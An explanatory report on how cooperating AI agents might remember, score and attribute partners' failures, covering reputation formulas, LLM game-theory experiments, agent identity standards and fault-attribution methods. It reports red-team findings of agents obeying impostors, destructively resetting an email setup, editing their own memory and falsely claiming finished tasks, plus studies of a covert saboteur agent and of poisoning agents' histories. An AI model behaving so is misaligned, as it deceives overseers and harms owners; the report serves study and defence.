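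The ambiguity is greatest when both players always cooperate. A record of any length then fits constant cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. It also fits an exploiter that is waiting for a more valuable job. An agent could defect once to see how its partner reacts, but the partner would then have to decide whether that defection was an accident.

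## What should an agent remember about past failures?

An agent that remembers only the last round responds to a partner's tenth defection as it did to the first, so it can't judge the partner by its record. But a longer memory can also lead an agent to keep retaliating for old defections when both agents would gain by stopping, or to keep trusting a partner that used to cooperate but has turned hostile.

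### Rules that use several past rounds

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied agents that count their partner's defections over the last n rounds. They used the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. No partner can gain by defecting against such an agent if the agent always cooperates after a clean record and, after k defections, cooperates with a probability of at most

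1 − (k/n) × (c/b).

Suppose b = 2 and c = 1. An agent that remembers ten rounds can cooperate up to 95% of the time after one defection. This limit falls by five percentage points with each further defection, to 50% after ten. An agent that remembers only one round has to drop to 50% after any defection.

The longer memory makes the first response milder but doesn't lower the total penalty. A defection stays in the count for ten rounds and reduces the partner's benefit by 5% in each. That adds up to half of one round's benefit, or 1 point, the same amount the partner saved by defecting. The agent can't ignore a single defection, because a partner could then defect once every ten rounds without penalty.

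Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, looked for rules that cooperate with copies of themselves, recover from errors within k rounds and retaliate for at least k rounds. Only one type of rule does all this. They call it all-or-none: the agent cooperates only if both players made the same move as each other in every one of the last k rounds. With k = 1 this is win-stay, lose-shift. With k = 2, a pair responds to an accident as two prudent Pavlov players do, with two rounds of mutual defection. Under the standard payoffs, a longer memory makes accidents more expensive and exploitation less profitable:

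| Rounds of memory (k) | Pair's loss from one accident | Constant defector earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.67 |

For fully patient players, the rule is stable if k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so one round is just enough. If exploiting a cooperator earned 5.5 points instead of 5, the agent would need two rounds.

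Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 rules that respond in a fixed way to the last two rounds, using an error rate of 1%. Only eleven were stable and cooperated almost fully with copies of themselves, and all eleven were all-or-none rules or delayed versions of them. But these rules use memory to punish for longer, not to judge the partner, so a tenth lapse brings the same k rounds of defection as a first.

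Agents that remember three rounds can recover from an error more gently. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports an exhaustive search of three-round rules, which found that about 7 trillion, or roughly one in 2.6 million, restore cooperation after an error and still resist exploitation. In the most common recovery path, the injured agent retaliates once and then both cooperate, as two contrite tit-for-tat players would.

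Longer memory helps most in long relationships because short ones produce too little history to use, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025). In the simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, extra memory raised cooperation much less when agents remembered only how many defections had occurred, not when.

### Keeping a running score

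An agent could store the raw history, which lets it reinterpret old events when new evidence arrives. But the history grows, and language models give uneven weight to different parts of a long record.

A running score is more compact. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, keep two totals for each partner, r for good conduct and s for bad. Before adding a new observation, the agent multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. If each round counts as one observation, the update is

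r ← λr + 1 and s ← λs after cooperation,

r ← λr and s ← λs + 1 after defection,

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A new partner scores 0.5. With λ = 0.9, a partner that has cooperated for a long time has r = 10 and s = 0, for a score of 11/12, or 0.92. One defection changes the totals to r = 9 and s = 1 and lowers the score to 0.83. After ten more cooperative rounds, the score has risen to 0.89. The agent forgets nothing at λ = 1 and remembers only the last round at λ = 0.

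The same factor determines how soon an honest agent recovers its standing and how soon an exploiter's past is forgotten. The table's middle column shows how many rounds a partner with a long clean record must defect before its score falls below 0.5. A partner with a long record of defection must cooperate for the same number of rounds to rise above 0.5. For the honest partner that defects in 10% of rounds and the exploiter that defects in 30%, the last column shows roughly how many of each the agent would misjudge at any given moment if it used the best cutoff between their scores.

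| Forgetting factor | Rounds to cross 0.5 in either direction | Partners misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 5% |
| 0.98 | 35 | under 1% |

An agent that forgets quickly notices a betrayal sooner but has too little evidence to tell an unlucky partner from a moderately greedy one. With a decay factor of 0.9 per round, its totals never exceed ten rounds' worth of evidence. An agent that forgets slowly judges steady partners well, but a trusted partner can exploit it for 35 rounds before losing its good reputation. The score also can't distinguish a partner that has just repaired a broken tool from an exploiter that has decided to cooperate for a while to avoid suspicion.

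An agent can protect itself against exploiters by forgetting bad conduct more slowly than good. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) describes a trust score with a smaller forgetting factor for good conduct than for bad. With factors of 0.9 for good conduct and 0.98 for bad, a trusted partner falls below 0.5 after 6 defections, and a long-term defector needs 80 cooperative rounds to get back to 0.5. This also penalizes accidents more heavily. An honest partner with a 10% error rate would average about 0.63, compared with 0.83 if both factors were 0.9.

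An agent should also weigh each past job by its size. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for more than $135,000. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. Their beta system can give more weight to valuable transactions, so a few small honest sales don't earn a seller enough trust to commit a large fraud.

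A single score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. If the agent forgets nothing, a newcomer and a partner with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones both score 0.5. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) therefore recommends storing a measure of confidence and the score's history alongside its current value.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested beta scores with language-model agents. Five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row, and one of them secretly aimed to make every negotiation fail. Some of the honest agents were hard bargainers, so a rejection could mean sabotage or just high demands. After each negotiation the agents reported one another's good and bad conduct, and only the resulting scores carried over to the next. With two hard bargainers in the group, honest agents gave the saboteur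 their lowest score in 90% to 95% of assessments. Changing the forgetting factor had little effect on detection, which was 86.5% at 0.5, 91.0% at 0.9 and 89.8% at 1, probably because the saboteur never changed its aim.

The agents made poor use of the scores without instructions on how to use them. In groups with one hard bargainer, agents running xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of games without scores, 35.5% with scores, and 68.5% when their instructions also explained how to use the scores. The scoring method could also produce false accusations. When agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one another on five fixed measures of obstruction, most of the votes they cast on distrusted agents' proposals were on proposals from honest hard bargainers.

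### Recording the cause and the repair

An agent can't learn why a failure happened from a score or a list of moves alone. A fuller entry might record that the partner overwrote the main file in round 14 while working from an outdated copy (confirmed in the log), that it restored the file the same day, and that nothing similar has happened in the 30 rounds since. The entry should also include any apology, although an apology is easier to fake than a restored file.

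Such entries help an agent notice when repetition makes an excuse less believable. The fourth outdated copy points to exploitation or to a fault that the partner isn't fixing, and the agent should respond to either more firmly than it did to the first. An agent can also combine the entries with a score, because Jøsang and Ismail allow one transaction to count as partly good and partly bad. A repaired failure could add half a point to both the good and bad totals. But an exploiter can supply plausible explanations, so the entry should separate what the partner claimed from what the agent checked.

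### When a longer history reduces cooperation

Language models can do worse with more history. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game (paying into a shared pot), the traveler's dilemma (in which cooperating means making the highest claim) and a trust game. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, and they had instructions to maximise long-term rewards. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

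Agents that saw no history usually cooperated little. Going from 2 visible rounds to 80 changed the cooperation rate as follows:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
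| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as declines, though some are small. Five of the seven models cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at both lengths. Some of the averages also combine very different runs. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma with a standard deviation of 47 points, so cooperation must have been almost complete in some runs and collapsed in others.

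Their explanation is that a stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays in view for dozens of rounds, and the growing list of defections makes further defection look normal. In the models' written reasoning, words expressing suspicion were about as frequent with long histories as with short ones, but words about cooperation were rarer with long histories. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about future gains.

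When an agent that saw 2 rounds played the trust game with one that saw 80, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was 28 percentage points. Longer memory may also reduce cooperation among people. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that people cooperated most when their memory was limited.

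Liu and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on reasoning from the public goods game that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose to at least 96% in all four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever happens.
- In the trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, although the history was as long as before. The contents of the record must therefore have caused much of the decline.
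- They had the models answer without writing out their reasoning. Llama 3.3 then cooperated in every round of the trust game with 80 visible rounds, compared with 7% when it reasoned. This didn't always help. Gemma 3 earned less in the trust game without written reasoning than with it.

All these results come from agents playing copies of themselves, with no exploiter present. A model that cooperates after reading 78 rounds of invented goodwill, or after training that favours cooperation, might also cooperate with a partner that is exploiting it.

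### When an agent loses its record

If old defections keep a feud going, deleting them might end it. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each agent played 20 rounds with the standard payoffs against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers either removed the opponent's defections from the visible history, cut the history to the last 3 or 7 rounds, or left it unchanged. For further comparison, some agents never saw any history.

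Monoli and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that erasing the defections deepened the collapse of cooperation. The table shows the change in cooperation after round 14, in percentage points.

| Change to the visible history | All agents | Agents shown the history | Agents never shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.4 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.1 | −4.2 | −6.0 |
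| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −4.4 | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −7.0 | −9.2 | −4.9 |

Cooperation fell about as much when the record was left unchanged as when it was altered. Among agents that could see the history, it fell less when the defections were removed, but that difference may be chance. Removing defections could not have affected agents that never saw the history, yet their results varied by more than 5 points between conditions.

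In the experiment, erasing defections from the agents' history did not restore cooperation. One likely reason is that the agents' own earlier arguments for defecting stayed in their instructions. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that had to write reflections on the game and by 2.7 among those that didn't. That gap also appeared when the history was intact, so it is due more to writing reflections than to erasing defections.

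The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues varied how much history agents could see throughout a relationship in which both would gain from cooperating. Monoli and colleagues made one late change in a relationship with a constant defector, where cooperating only loses points, so less cooperation was the better response. The remedies also differed, because invented cooperation gives an agent a reason to trust its partner, while a deletion only removes a reason for distrust, and the opponent's next defection gives it a new one.

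Neither study shows whether an agent with a long record can forgive an honest partner's errors and still resist an exploiter. To find out, researchers would have to pair the same agent with both kinds of partner and vary the length and form of its record. They should also use stronger models, since most of the models in these studies are small or old.

### When the record is wrong

Any summary of a partner's past moves loses information. If an agent weights all rounds equally, a partner that defects five times and then cooperates five times gets the same beta score as one that does the reverse, although the first is improving and the second is getting worse. Discounting older rounds with λ = 0.9 gives the first partner 0.60 and the second 0.40, but these scores still don't show whether the agent or its partner defected first. An agent should therefore record its own moves alongside its partner's,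 or it may mistake retaliation for aggression, as Gemini did.

An agent that summarizes its notes may keep the record of a failure but lose the reason for it. Suppose the agent regularly rewrites its summary, and each rewrite has a 90% chance of preserving the reason. After ten rewrites, the reason survives in only about 35% of cases. The agent can avoid this compounding loss by writing each summary from the original entries rather than from the previous summary.

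Someone may also alter the record on purpose. Monoli and colleagues describe selective editing of an agent's interaction log as a realistic threat that researchers have hardly studied. Liu and colleagues' experiment with invented histories suggests that such editing could work well, since an exploiter that can write to its victim's memory can give itself a clean past. An attacker could also insert false defections to turn two honest agents against each other. An append-only ledger prevents agents from changing old entries, but they can still add false ones.

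Honest agents' records can also disagree, for example after a perception error. Even agents with identical records of the moves can reach opposite conclusions if they forget at different rates. After a long-term defector has cooperated for ten rounds, an agent with λ = 0.8 scores it at 0.78, and one with λ = 0.98 scores it at 0.20. The first agent is ready to work with it again, while the second still treats it as a defector.

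Agents can limit the damage by comparing entries before they retaliate. If they can't agree on what happened, the injured agent could record the event as half good and half bad. With λ = 0.9, an established partner's score would then fall from 0.92 to 0.88 instead of 0.83. But this rule rewards agents for denying their defections. An exploiter that defects in 30% of rounds and disputes every defection would average 0.79, close to the 0.83 of an honest partner that errs in 10% of rounds and admits each error.

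The agent should therefore count disputes separately. If the shared system garbles 1% of entries, an honest pair has about a 0.3% chance of five or more disputes in 100 rounds. A count that high suggests that the system is less reliable than they thought or that one of them is lying, but it doesn't show which.

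## How can a failure be tied to the agent that caused it?

A record of past failures is useful to an agent only if it can tell whether the record belongs to its current partner. Online, a new name is often free, and one company can run thousands of agents, each under a different name. Even when names are reliable, several agents may have handled the same piece of work, and the harmed agent has to find out which of them caused the failure. Agents that didn't observe the failure have to rely on what others report.

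### New names and false crowds

An agent whitewashes its record when it drops a name with a bad history and returns under a new one. With the standard payoffs, it can defect on a cooperator, earn 2 points more than it would by cooperating, and come back as a stranger. If everyone trusts strangers, it can do this every round and average 5 points per round.

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive when players can change their names freely. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and everyone can see the full history of every name. Newcomers replace some of the players after each round, and players occasionally make mistakes. When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation with a mild rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A defector that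 can change its name escapes this punishment. Threatening to end all cooperation after any defection would still deter it, but in a large population someone would soon defect by accident and end cooperation for everyone.

Distrusting newcomers works better. Newcomers cooperate with established players, which defect on them some of the time, and this makes a new name less attractive than an old one with a clean history. The same idea works with the standard payoffs. Suppose established agents defect on a newcomer with probability q in its first round. The newcomer then gets 0 instead of 3, so it expects to lose 3q. A patient agent gains nothing by cheating and rejoining if 3q ≥ 2, which means q must be at least 2/3. An honest newcomer then loses 2 points on average, exactly what a cheat would have gained. (This assumes that newcomers are few, so that each one meets an established agent.)

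Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population with occasional errors. An established name has to be worth more than a new one by at least the gain from cheating, or players will cheat and rejoin under a new name. Letting established players take from newcomers creates this difference with the least waste, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to another player. In practice, the dues can be milder than defection. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping, and when people traded playing cards online, the trader without a reputation sent first.

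In their model, the average player loses about half the payoff from one round of mutual cooperation. This loss is roughly 5% of a player's total if players stay for ten rounds on average, and 14% if they stay for four. Distrust therefore does more harm among agents that exist for a single task, as many language-model agents do, than among longer-lasting ones.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich exploiter will keep out honest participants with little money. It would also have to grow with the size of the largest job an agent might be tempted to spoil. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each participant can obtain only once per "arena", such as one marketplace. The issuer checks who is applying and signs the new name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Nobody can then link the name to its owner, and anyone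 without a certificate gets no trust. Honest newcomers no longer suffer because of the cheats. But the issuer must be able to tell two applicants apart, and copies of a program have no identity documents, so the certificate has to go to the person or company behind them.

Such certificates would also hinder Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Fake accounts can distort a reputation in the same way. Under the beta formula, a partner with 3 good reports and 7 bad ones scores 0.33. Adding 20 fake good reports raises the score to 0.75.

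Fake accounts also undermine forgiveness. An agent that plays tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against a partner's first defection, so an exploiter with twenty names can defect twenty times without retaliation. Dues make this unprofitable because the exploiter has to pay them for each name. Dues do not deter invented reports if the fake accounts deal only with one another.

### What counts as the same agent?

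*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of an agent's identity. It can mean the model, which anyone with the weights can copy; the configured agent, whose system prompt, tools and persona can all change; or the process running on a particular machine at a particular moment. An agent may also carry an authorisation from a person or organisation, which defines what the agent may do on their behalf but not what it is.

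Chan and colleagues use "instance" to mean a model set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. A record could be tied to the instance, the model, the operator that sets up and runs the agent, or the user it works for. Each choice covers some causes of failure but not others.

| Record attaches to | Causes it can reveal | How to escape a bad record | Who else suffers from it |
|---|---|---|---|
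| Instance | Corrupted memory, a compromised session | Start a new copy | Almost nobody |
| Model | Weaknesses that all copies share | Switch to another model | Everyone else who uses the model |
| Operator | Bad prompts, broken tools, poor maintenance | Set up a new company | The operator's other customers |
| User | Harmful or conflicting instructions | Borrow someone else's account | Other agents working for the same user |

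The record of a single instance is usually too short to show whether it is exploiting its partner. Even the exploiter that defects in 30% of rounds takes about 17 rounds to identify. If each instance works for only five rounds, there is rarely enough evidence against any one of them, but a combined record of the operator's successive instances would reach 17 rounds during the fourth.

Pooling evidence from all copies of a model assumes that they behave alike. This is doubtful, because Ye and colleagues found that the layout of a prompt alone can change how often a model cooperates. A company that deploys the model with a sensible prompt shouldn't be held responsible for the failures of a company that doesn't. It is better to attach the main record to the operator, which controls the prompt and tools and has something to lose. Each entry should still name the instance, the model version and,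 where privacy allows, the user, so that a partner can see whether the failures have anything in common.

Updates need their own rule. If every update started a fresh record, an operator could whitewash a bad record by releasing a trivial update. If updates changed nothing, partners would keep punishing a fault that the operator had fixed, or keep trusting a new version for the old one's good behavior. One compromise is to keep the record but cut its weight, for instance to a tenth. An agent with 90 good rounds and 10 bad ones would drop only from 0.89 to 0.83 on the beta score. Five defections by the new version would then bring it down to 0.59, compared with 0.85 if the old record kept its full weight. An agent with 10 good rounds and 90 bad ones would rise only from 0.11 to 0.17 after one update. But three updates in a row would lift it to 0.48, close to a newcomer's 0.5, so the rule would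 also have to limit how often an operator can use it.

Legal responsibility doesn't yet settle how to tie a failure to the agent that caused it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who should pay when an agent exceeds its user's travel budget or buys something the user had ruled out.

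### Identity systems and how far they have got

Chan and colleagues propose three pieces of infrastructure. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep this link private and reveal it only when someone has a claim. Certificates contain checkable statements about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. An agent ID gives each instance a unique identifier and carries the identity binding and certificates. It could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which matters if an agent splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless. The access tokens that online services issue today can't link sub-agents this way or identify an agent across services.

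A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without. An attacker can also steal an agent's ID, and the attacker's actions would then damage the innocent agent's record.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) addresses the risk that an operator earns trust with one program and then secretly runs another. It treats the program's code as the agent's identity, ties that identity to an operator who has passed a biometric check, and uses cryptographic proofs to show that the code that ran was the registered code. This makes such a substitution hard, but it also gives every revised program a new identity, so a lasting record would still have to be tied to the operator.

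By late 2026, standards covered only part of what is needed to trace a failure to an agent. Otsuka and colleagues' survey found that systems for proving which process is making a request were ready for use. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a person, could handle a single act of delegation but not a chain in which agents appoint further agents. No standard covered an agent's whole life from registration to removal. Practice lagged behind even these standards, with only 21.9% of organisations giving agents their own identities and 45.6% running them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a service. If five agents share a key and one of them deletes a file, the service's log doesn't show which one did it.

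In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project at NIST, the US federal standards agency, to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October, NIST was still publishing general principles, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

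That leaves out the agents most likely to whitewash. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single governing organisation can issue identities and read every log. Organisations that share a system can require identities and log access through membership rules. In an open environment, an agent may meet partners whose identities nobody vouches for, so dues are its main protection.

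NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identifier, bound to the user or system that operates it. It also recommends short-lived credentials for short-lived agents, because a stolen key that expires within the hour does less damage. Reputation requires a lasting identity, which is compatible with temporary credentials if they all point to the same permanent operator. The technical means for this largely exist between businesses, but consumers often give an agent their own password, and the business it deals with may then struggle to tell the agent from its user.

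Permanent identifiers also threaten people's privacy. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests can show what someone is trying to achieve and under what constraints, for example a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the person to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, different services could link its requests and work this out. Friedman and Resnick's certificates would prevent this, since a participant has an unrelated name in each arena. But they would also let an exploiter expelled from one marketplace join another with no record of the expulsion.

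### Mistaken identity in a live test

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and some were vulnerable to impersonation. Discord users can change their display names, so an agent that identifies people by display name alone can mistake a stranger for its owner.

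A failure can be hard to assign even when everyone's name is known, as one case shows. Natalie, a researcher, asked her colleague Chris's agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and then did the reset, which left it without access to its mail.

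Chris would have found that an agent had broken an email account. A record that named only Ash would leave out the person who asked for the reset, and the operator, who was the injured party, would be wrongly blamed if named alone. In this case the chat logs preserved the whole exchange. Ash's own report would have been weaker evidence, because the agents could edit their own memory and instruction files, and several said they had finished tasks when they hadn't.

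The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents, against the software's security advice. A business that follows the advice should see fewer of these problems, but an agent that deals with other companies' agents can't avoid strangers altogether.

### Tolerating faults without explaining them

Sometimes a group doesn't need to know who failed. In a system built from many computers, some may send wrong or contradictory messages because they are defective or because an attacker controls them. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

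To withstand f faulty machines, a system generally needs 3f + 1. Suppose n machines each compute an answer. The f faulty ones may never reply, so the system can't wait for more than n − f answers. But the silent machines may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers it has received are from faulty machines. The other n − 2f must outnumber them:

n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four machines can withstand one fault and seven can withstand two. These numbers hold whether a fault is an accident or an attack, so the system doesn't need to distinguish them, and nobody has to retaliate.

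This protection suits language-model agents less well than ordinary computers. It requires honest machines to give the same answer, but two honest coding agents may write different programs that both work. It also requires that no more than f machines fail at once. If four independent agents each fail 10% of the time, two or more fail together in about 5% of cases. Four copies of one model may all fail on the same input, as Carlini's agents did, and then the group is no more reliable than a single agent. A Sybil attack has a similar effect, because one party may be posing as three of the four voters. If only two agents work together and they disagree, neither has a majority.

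*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) presents the BAR model, which takes motive into account by classing participants as Byzantine, altruistic or rational. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when they would benefit from breaking them, rational ones break the rules only when they benefit, and Byzantine ones may do anything for any reason. The researchers built a backup service in which members store one another's files. A rational member would prefer to have its own files stored and delete everyone else's, so the service ensures that members don't benefit from doing this. It uses redundancy to cope with a limited number of Byzantine members.

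Engineers can use the model to separate exploitation from other faults when they design a system, but not to classify a particular failure. If a file is lost, the member storing it may have deleted it to save space, or its disk may have broken. The designers no longer need to know which happened. If members never gain by deleting files, rational members stop doing it, and most of the remaining losses must have some other cause.

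### Proving who deviated

A group that wants to exclude or repair a faulty member needs to identify it. PeerReview, introduced by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel in 2007, does this with logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each machine records every message it sends or receives. Every entry includes a hash, a short code computed from all the entries before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The machine signs its latest hash and attaches it to each message. If it shows two partners different histories, they can expose it by comparing the signed hashes.

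Other machines act as witnesses. They take the inputs in a machine's log, run them through a correct copy of its software, and compare the results with what the machine sent. A mismatch is proof that any third party can check. If a machine refuses to hand over its log, the witnesses can only suspect it, and they drop the suspicion once it complies. The design ensures that an honest machine can always clear itself.

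A log of this kind would settle many disputes between agents whose records differ. Suppose a tracker loses an entry and one agent thinks the other never delivered. If the receiving agent's software signs for each delivery automatically, the sender can produce the receipt. But the log proves only that a machine departed from its program, and a bug produces the same mismatch as a deliberate change to the software.

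Replaying a language-model agent is harder, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues note. A witness that reruns the agent and gets a different answer has therefore proved nothing. It can still check things that have a definite right answer, such as whether the agent stayed within its spending limit, ran the tests it said it had run, or overwrote a file after receiving notice that the file had changed. This last check bears on intent, because an agent that never received the notice has a good excuse. But an agent that did receive it may not have taken it into account, because agents often leave messages unread.

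### Finding the decisive mistake

A team of agents can produce a wrong result even if every agent followed its instructions. Someone then has to read the log and decide where the work went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, human annotators marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

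The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step that caused it was right in 14.2%. The model identified the agent more accurately when shown the whole log at once, but found the step more accurately when going through the log step by step.

Later methods improved on this by considering how the outcome would change if a step were different. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), a model predicts whether the task would have succeeded if a suspect step had gone right. On the same benchmark, this method found the decisive step in 47% of the logs from automatically generated teams and 29% of the logs from human-designed teams. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures with known causes, produced by inserting errors into successful runs and by correcting steps in failed runs until the task succeeded.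 The small model outperformed much larger general-purpose models.

An accuracy of 53.5% is far too low to justify punishing an agent after one failure, because nearly half the accusations would be wrong. The method can still be useful over many failures. Suppose one member of a five-agent team causes every failure, and the wrong accusations fall evenly on the other four. After 20 failures, the culprit will have about 11 accusations and each of the others 2 or 3. But if the method tends to blame whichever agent touched the file last, more failures will strengthen the case against an innocent agent.

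The failures in the benchmark came from teams that were trying to do their task. A method's accuracy on these ordinary mistakes doesn't show how well it would identify a saboteur, who could arrange its work so that the visible damage appears in another agent's step. Identifying the decisive step also doesn't show why the agent went wrong. An agent that passes on a wrong figure in step 12 may have misread its source, or may have wanted the project to fail.

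### What other agents hear

Once an agent has identified who failed, it can tell others, and the risk of losing future partners may deter a defector that would never meet the same victim again. But a report that an agent "defected" can be accurate and still mislead. For example, an agent might play strict tit-for-tat in ten-round matches where half its partners always defect and the rest never do. It never defects first, but it retaliates in nine of the ten rounds against each defector, so 45% of all its moves are defections. A simple count of defections would make it look worse than an exploiter that defects in 30% of rounds.

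A fairer record has to account for the partner's conduct. How much information it must include depends on which kinds of retaliation should not count against an agent.

| A defection counts against an agent if | The record must contain | Retaliating while the exploiter keeps defecting | Retaliating once the exploiter cooperates again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens at all | The agent's move | Counts | Counts |
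| The partner cooperated in that round | Both moves | Excused | Counts |
| The partner was in good standing | Both moves and the partner's earlier standing | Excused | Excused |

Contrite tit-for-tat needs the last of these rules, because the second would count a partner's deserved retaliation as exploitation. Friedman and Resnick's players likewise keep a clean record when the shared rule calls for their defection. But to apply the rule, an observer has to know the partner's standing, which depends on how the partner treated earlier partners and on the standing of those partners. Friedman and Resnick assume that everybody sees the entire history. In practice, a registry could update each agent's standing after every round.

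A mistake in such a registry does more harm than a mistake in one agent's memory. If the registry wrongly puts an honest agent in bad standing, every partner can defect on that agent without losing its own good standing. If the agent doesn't know it is in bad standing, these defections seem unprovoked. The registry then records its retaliation as further evidence against it.

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, analyse the second rule in the table. Each player has two encounters, and only defecting on a cooperator leaves a public mark. Some players are honest and cooperate with anyone who has no mark. Li and Lukyanov find that erasing marks at random doesn't increase cooperation. Nobody in their model defects by accident, so erasure can only weaken the deterrent. The result therefore doesn't count against clearing a mark after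 an honest error.

They also find that adding honest players can reduce cooperation when exploitation is very profitable. If it pays three times as much as mutual cooperation, their formulas show that raising the honest share from 55% to 60% can lower the rate at which players cooperate in their first encounter, if their partner has no mark, from about 85% to 75%. But if slightly more players cooperated than the formulas predict, cooperating would become more attractive to the rest. Full cooperation is also stable at both shares, so the result is a weak reason to worry about having too many honest agents.

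Reports can also be false from the start. *Agents of Chaos* includes a case in which agents passed libellous claims to one another. Repetition makes such claims look better supported than they are. In the worked example, one defection triples the odds that a partner is an exploiter, raising an agent's estimate of that probability from 10% to 25%. If the agent hears about the same defection from three acquaintances and counts it three times, its estimate rises from 10% to 75%. All three may have heard the story from a single source, which may have invented it.

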